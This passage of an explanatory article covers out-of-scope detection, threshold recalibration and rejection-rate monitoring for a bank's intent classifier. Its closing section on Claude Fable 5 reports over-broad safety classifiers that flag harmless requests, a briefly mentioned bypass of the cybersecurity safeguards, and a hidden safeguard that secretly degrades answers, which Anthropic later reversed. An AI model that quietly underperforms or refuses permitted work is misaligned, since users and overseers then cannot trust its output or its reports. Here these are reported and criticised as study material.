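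Prajapati and Pushp tried refitting the threshold using only in-scope requests, and as expected it recovered none of the lost AUROC. Changing the score worked better. When they used the Mahalanobis distance both before and after the update, AUROC on CLINC150 dropped by 0.004 instead of 0.078, so most of the damage there was to the model's confidence, not to its hidden representation of the requests. The drop was smaller on every dataset but never disappeared, and on SNIPS it was still 0.091.

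Their recommended fix combines the Mahalanobis score with a constraint on LoRA that protects the main directions of the original weights. The constraint adds very little. On CLINC150, AUROC after the update was 0.970 with the new score alone and 0.971 with both. The fix has several weaknesses:

- On BANKING77 and HWU64, its confidence interval overlapped that of the unrepaired model. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because they use a multiplier meant for larger samples. With the usual correction for five runs, the intervals on SNIPS overlap as well, although all five drops in the top-probability column remain above zero.
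- It doesn't reliably restore accuracy on the old intents.
- The Mahalanobis score can reject supported requests in unusual wording, as it did in the paraphrase test described earlier, and these experiments don't test for that.

Retraining all of the model's weights did less damage than LoRA on every dataset, with an AUROC of 0.947 on CLINC150 and 0.861 on SNIPS. However, Prajapati and Pushp also used a much lower learning rate for full retraining, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reduced the damage.

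### Thresholds can fail while accuracy holds

A threshold can also go out of date even when the classifier still chooses the right labels. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, studied this with conformal prediction sets, which contain every label that passes a threshold. They chose the threshold to give 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct label for 90% of requests. They then fine-tuned five language models on one task after another and kept using the old threshold.

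Over seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. Shihab and colleagues give the typical ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss as 3.4, though dividing these two averages gives 3.8. In the worst case, coverage for the largest Llama 3 model they tested fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

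One of their most striking examples is weaker than it looks, because the model's accuracy had little room to fall. The small model started at 30% accuracy on a task with three possible labels, about the same as guessing. After it was trained on the sentiment of film reviews, its accuracy on that task changed by only two points, while its coverage fell from 87% to 34%.

The main result is still plausible because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, while a threshold depends on the scores themselves. Fine-tuning can shift every score without changing the top label. In one experiment, the change in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variance in coverage loss, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. A bank can therefore get an early warning, without needing labels, by plotting the old and new versions' scores on the same requests.

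The next table shows what happened to the largest Llama 3 model on a sequence that mixed several kinds of task.

| What the team did | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Kept the old threshold | 33.1 points |
| Kept the old threshold but mixed 5% of old examples into training | 22.8 points |
| Refitted one threshold on the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| Refitted one threshold for all tasks together | 5.6 points |
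| Refitted a threshold for each task, with 200 labelled examples | 1.8 points |

Mixing in old examples is worth doing because it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but it didn't protect the threshold. With 50 labelled examples per task instead of 200, separate thresholds still lost 4.8 points of coverage.

Updating the classifier breaks the conformal guarantee because the old scores and the new ones no longer come from the same source. *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning* (Gao and Liu, 2025) identifies the same problem in models that learn tasks in sequence. Refitting the threshold restores the guarantee, which covers only requests that have a correct label. At the bank, a refitted gate would again reject about 5% of in-scope requests, but it might catch far fewer unknown ones than before, so the bank has to measure recall again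 after refitting.

### A release procedure

The bank can apply one procedure to every update:

1. It stores the current model, policy, thresholds and test results together as one version, so that it can return to them.
2. It corrects the labels of any test requests whose right answer has changed. As AI Engineer points out in an explainer on continual learning, preserving an answer that a policy change made obsolete is not a success.
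3. It runs the old and new versions on the same requests. Some come from the permanent test set and some from recent traffic.
4. It refits the thresholds on labelled requests that neither version has used in training.
5. It repeats the checks in the table below.
6. It runs the new version on live traffic for a few days without acting on the results, and staff read a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagree.

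The limits in the last column are invented. A real bank would set its own based on how much harm each error does, and write them down before seeing any results.

| What to check | After a change of | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the far, near and held-out groups, each reported separately | Labels or weights | A fall of 5 points in any group that chance is unlikely to explain |
| False rejections for each purpose, including paraphrases | Labels or weights | More than 10% for any purpose |
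| Accuracy on the old purposes | Labels or weights | A fall of more than 2 points |
| Share of wrongly accepted requests that go to a new purpose | Labels | Several times the new purpose's share of the label set |
| Flip test for each changed rule | Rules | Fewer than 90 of 100 requests flip correctly |
| Flip tests for the existing rules | Rules or weights | Any rule does clearly worse than in the old version |
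| Confidence and accuracy for each purpose and harm category | Rules, labels or weights | A gap of 10 points or more |
| Share of outputs that the program can't read | Rules or weights | Any clear increase |

Many updates change more than one thing. If the bank adds a purpose and retrains the classifier, it changes both the labels and the weights. The weights also change when a supplier replaces the language model behind its service, even if the bank does nothing. The bank should therefore ask the supplier for a fixed version and test any replacement before using it.

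Running both versions on the same requests helps most when the results are close. Suppose the old version catches 320 of 400 near requests and the new one catches 300. If each version ran on a separate sample, this five-point fall could easily be chance. But if both ran on the same sample, and the old version caught 35 requests that the new one missed while the new one caught 15 that the old one missed, the evidence is stronger. Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one test in a hundred, so the bank should block the release.

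Blocking a release also has a drawback, since the old rules stay in force. If the update was meant to stop a new kind of fraud, the bank needs a stopgap, such as sending every request on the subject to staff until the new version passes.

### Watching the rejection rate

After release, the bank doesn't know the right answer for most requests, but it can count how many its gate rejects. If the rejection rate rises from 5% to 20%, something has changed. It is hard to tell when a rise is more than chance, especially if someone checks the rate every few minutes. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check at the end, and repeated checks produce many more false alarms.

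SCOPE, the framework whose linear probe appeared earlier, includes a test that allows for continuous checking. Li and colleagues use it to show that a gate rejects a stream of unknown requests more often than normal traffic, and the bank can use the same calculation as an alarm. It chooses a baseline rejection rate $p_0$, a higher rate $p_1$ that it wants to detect, and a false-alarm level $\alpha$. The evidence $E$ starts at 1 and changes with each request:

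$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if the gate rejects the request} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if the gate accepts it} \end{cases}$$

The alarm sounds when $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the bank uses the 5.5% bound calculated earlier as its baseline and wants to detect a rate of 20% with a 1% false-alarm level, then:

- Each rejection multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.055, or 3.64.
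- Each acceptance multiplies it by 0.80/0.945, or 0.847.
- The alarm sounds at 100.

If the gate's true rejection rate is 5.5%, the average multiplier is 0.055 × 3.64 + 0.945 × 0.847, which is exactly 1 with unrounded multipliers. The test is then like a series of fair bets starting with £1. The chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the player continues or how often they check their total.

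If the gate rejects 20% of requests, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.2 × 1.291 − 0.8 × 0.167, or about 0.125 per request. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100, whose logarithm is 4.605. That takes about 4.605/0.125, or 37 requests, which is just over five minutes of traffic at the bank. The logarithm grows on average only if the true rejection rate is above about 11.4%.

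| True rejection rate | Requests before the alarm, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | Evidence tends to shrink |
| 15% | About 88 |
| 20% | About 37 |
| 30% | About 17 |

Li and colleagues set $p_1$ to 30% in most of their experiments. With this value, the alarm sounds sooner after a large rise, but the evidence grows only when the rate is above about 15%.

The bank needs to make two adjustments before using the test on real traffic. The first is to raise the baseline from 5.5%, which is the rejection rate for in-scope requests only. On an ordinary day the bank's gate rejects 780 of 10,000 requests, or 7.8%, because some of them are out of scope. At that rate, the bound on the chance of a false alarm is about 8% instead of 1%. Raising the baseline to 9% solves this, but the alarm then takes about 81 requests to go off when the rejection rate is 20%.

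The bank also has to restart the test regularly, because the evidence shrinks during quiet periods. At the 9% baseline, each request reduces the evidence by about as much as each request adds after a rise to 20%. If the rise came after 5,000 requests at the baseline, the test would need roughly another 5,000 to recover. Restarting every 400 requests avoids this but requires over 9,000 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm level would allow about 90 false alarms. With a level of 1 in 10,000, the bank should expect fewer than one a year. The alarm would then take about 163 requests, or 23 minutes, to go off.

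### What the alarm can and cannot detect

The alarm responds only to requests that the gate rejects. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a linear probe raised the alarm on every stream of far requests. But on closely related banking intents, where the probe caught very few unknown requests, it raised the alarm on about 1% of the streams. The test set therefore still needs near requests, even when the rejection rate is monitored.

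The alarm can also go off when all the requests are in scope. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, it went off on every stream of paraphrased requests, even though the service supported all of those requests. When the alarm goes off at the bank, staff can read 50 recent rejections to find out why.

| What staff find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests on one unsupported subject | New traffic, perhaps after a news story | Write a standard reply and consider a new purpose |
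| Questions about something the bank has just launched | A changed product | Update the scope and the label set |
| Supported requests in unfamiliar wording | A new channel or group of customers | Add examples, retrain and recalibrate |
| Supported requests in ordinary wording, ever since the release | An unlucky calibration set or a faulty update | Recalibrate with more requests or return to the old version |

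A calibration set of only 199 requests may well be unrepresentative by chance, and a change in the mix of requests can cause a similar problem. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* proposes estimating the new mix of subjects and reweighting the calibration data to match it. Reweighting could help if customers start asking more about familiar subjects, but the old calibration data contains no requests about an entirely new subject.

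A fall in the rejection rate can be more serious than a rise, because it may mean that the gate has started to accept unknown requests. The test above detects only rises, so the bank should also track how many requests each purpose receives. If a new purpose receives three times as many requests as expected, staff should read some of them.

The bank also needs to label some of the requests its gate accepts. On an ordinary day, 100 of the 9,220 accepted requests are out of scope, so a random sample of 400 would contain only about four of them. Staff can find more by also reading the accepted requests with the highest rejection scores. They should keep the two samples separate, because only the random one gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

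Li and colleagues tested their method on stored requests in random order, and they warn that real traffic may change over time or react to the system. For example, customers who get a refusal often try again, so one person can produce several rejections in a row. The bank could reduce this effect by counting only the first rejection in each conversation.

### From unknown requests to new labels

Some unknown requests show what customers want the assistant to do next. Suppose staff sort four weeks of rejections by subject and find about 45 overdraft questions a day, or 1,260 in total. The bank decides to support them, and adds the new purpose as follows:

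1. It defines the purpose and its limits. "Can you raise my overdraft limit?" belongs to it, but "What would a loan cost instead?" still belongs to loan rates.
2. It searches the accepted requests for overdraft questions as well. The rejected ones are those the gate could already recognise as unusual, so a classifier trained only on them might keep sending the others to "ask about loan rates".
3. Two people label the requests, and the bank divides them into separate sets for training, calibration and testing.
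4. It removes overdraft questions from the examples of unknown requests.
5. It trains the classifier on old and new purposes together, adds fresh near requests to the test set, and runs the release procedure.

The fourth step also makes the test results harder to compare. If overdraft questions were the easiest near requests to catch, recall on the near group will fall when the bank removes them, even if the classifier hasn't changed. So the bank should recalculate the old version's recall without the overdraft questions.

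Collecting a few more examples may not prevent the damage that Prajapati and Pushp found. Across their five datasets, the average AUROC after the update was 0.826 with one example per new intent and 0.787 with five. This suggests that how the model trains on the examples matters as well as how many there are, but it doesn't prove that fewer are better, because the results with one example varied a lot.

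The bank should not make every frequent subject a purpose. The question about manual transfer checks needed a new rule instead. Weather questions may be common, but the bank can leave them unknown indefinitely. If most of the rejected requests on a subject are supported requests in unusual wording, the bank should add them to the existing purpose's training examples.

### Claude Fable 5

These choices affect widely used products such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model launched with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user receives a notice.

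Anthropic gave several reasons for this design. It considered the model capable enough to help people carry out serious cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. The same request can come from a researcher or an attacker, and attackers have strong reasons to try to get around the classifiers. The company also wanted to release the model quickly, so it accepted broader classifiers than it wanted. It argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was much better for the user than a refusal.

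The classifiers were active in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's early data. This figure is an overall rejection rate, like the bank's 7.8%, so it doesn't show how many flagged requests were harmless or how the rate varied between users. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist may have triggered the classifiers in nearly every session.

Anthropic had warned that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and users soon found examples. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." Anthropic keeps all traffic on the model for 30 days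 to find such mistakes and for other safety purposes.

A fourth safeguard caused more anger because users could not see it. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as questions about large-scale training systems. It would make the answers less useful by changing the prompt or the model's internal processing, rather than openly switching models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break them.

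Understanding AI reports two main objections. Researchers who test models or study AI in the public interest could get misleading results without knowing why, and users would find it hard to trust any answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned." Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access (Fortune, 2026).

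A hidden safeguard also makes monitoring harder. Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the company loses one of its best sources of corrected labels.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change to the safeguard's description. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether.

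The next update made the classifiers stricter. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method revealed only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

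Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gains little. A wider margin works much like a stricter threshold at the bank.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it again. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the switch to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it, so professional biologists gain much less than people with questions about their lab results.

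Anthropic uses a cascade for cybersecurity on Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes any suspicious request to a second model for a closer check. These checks flag requests less often than those on Fable 5.

Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from telling harmless requests from harmful ones better and how much came from flagging fewer requests overall.
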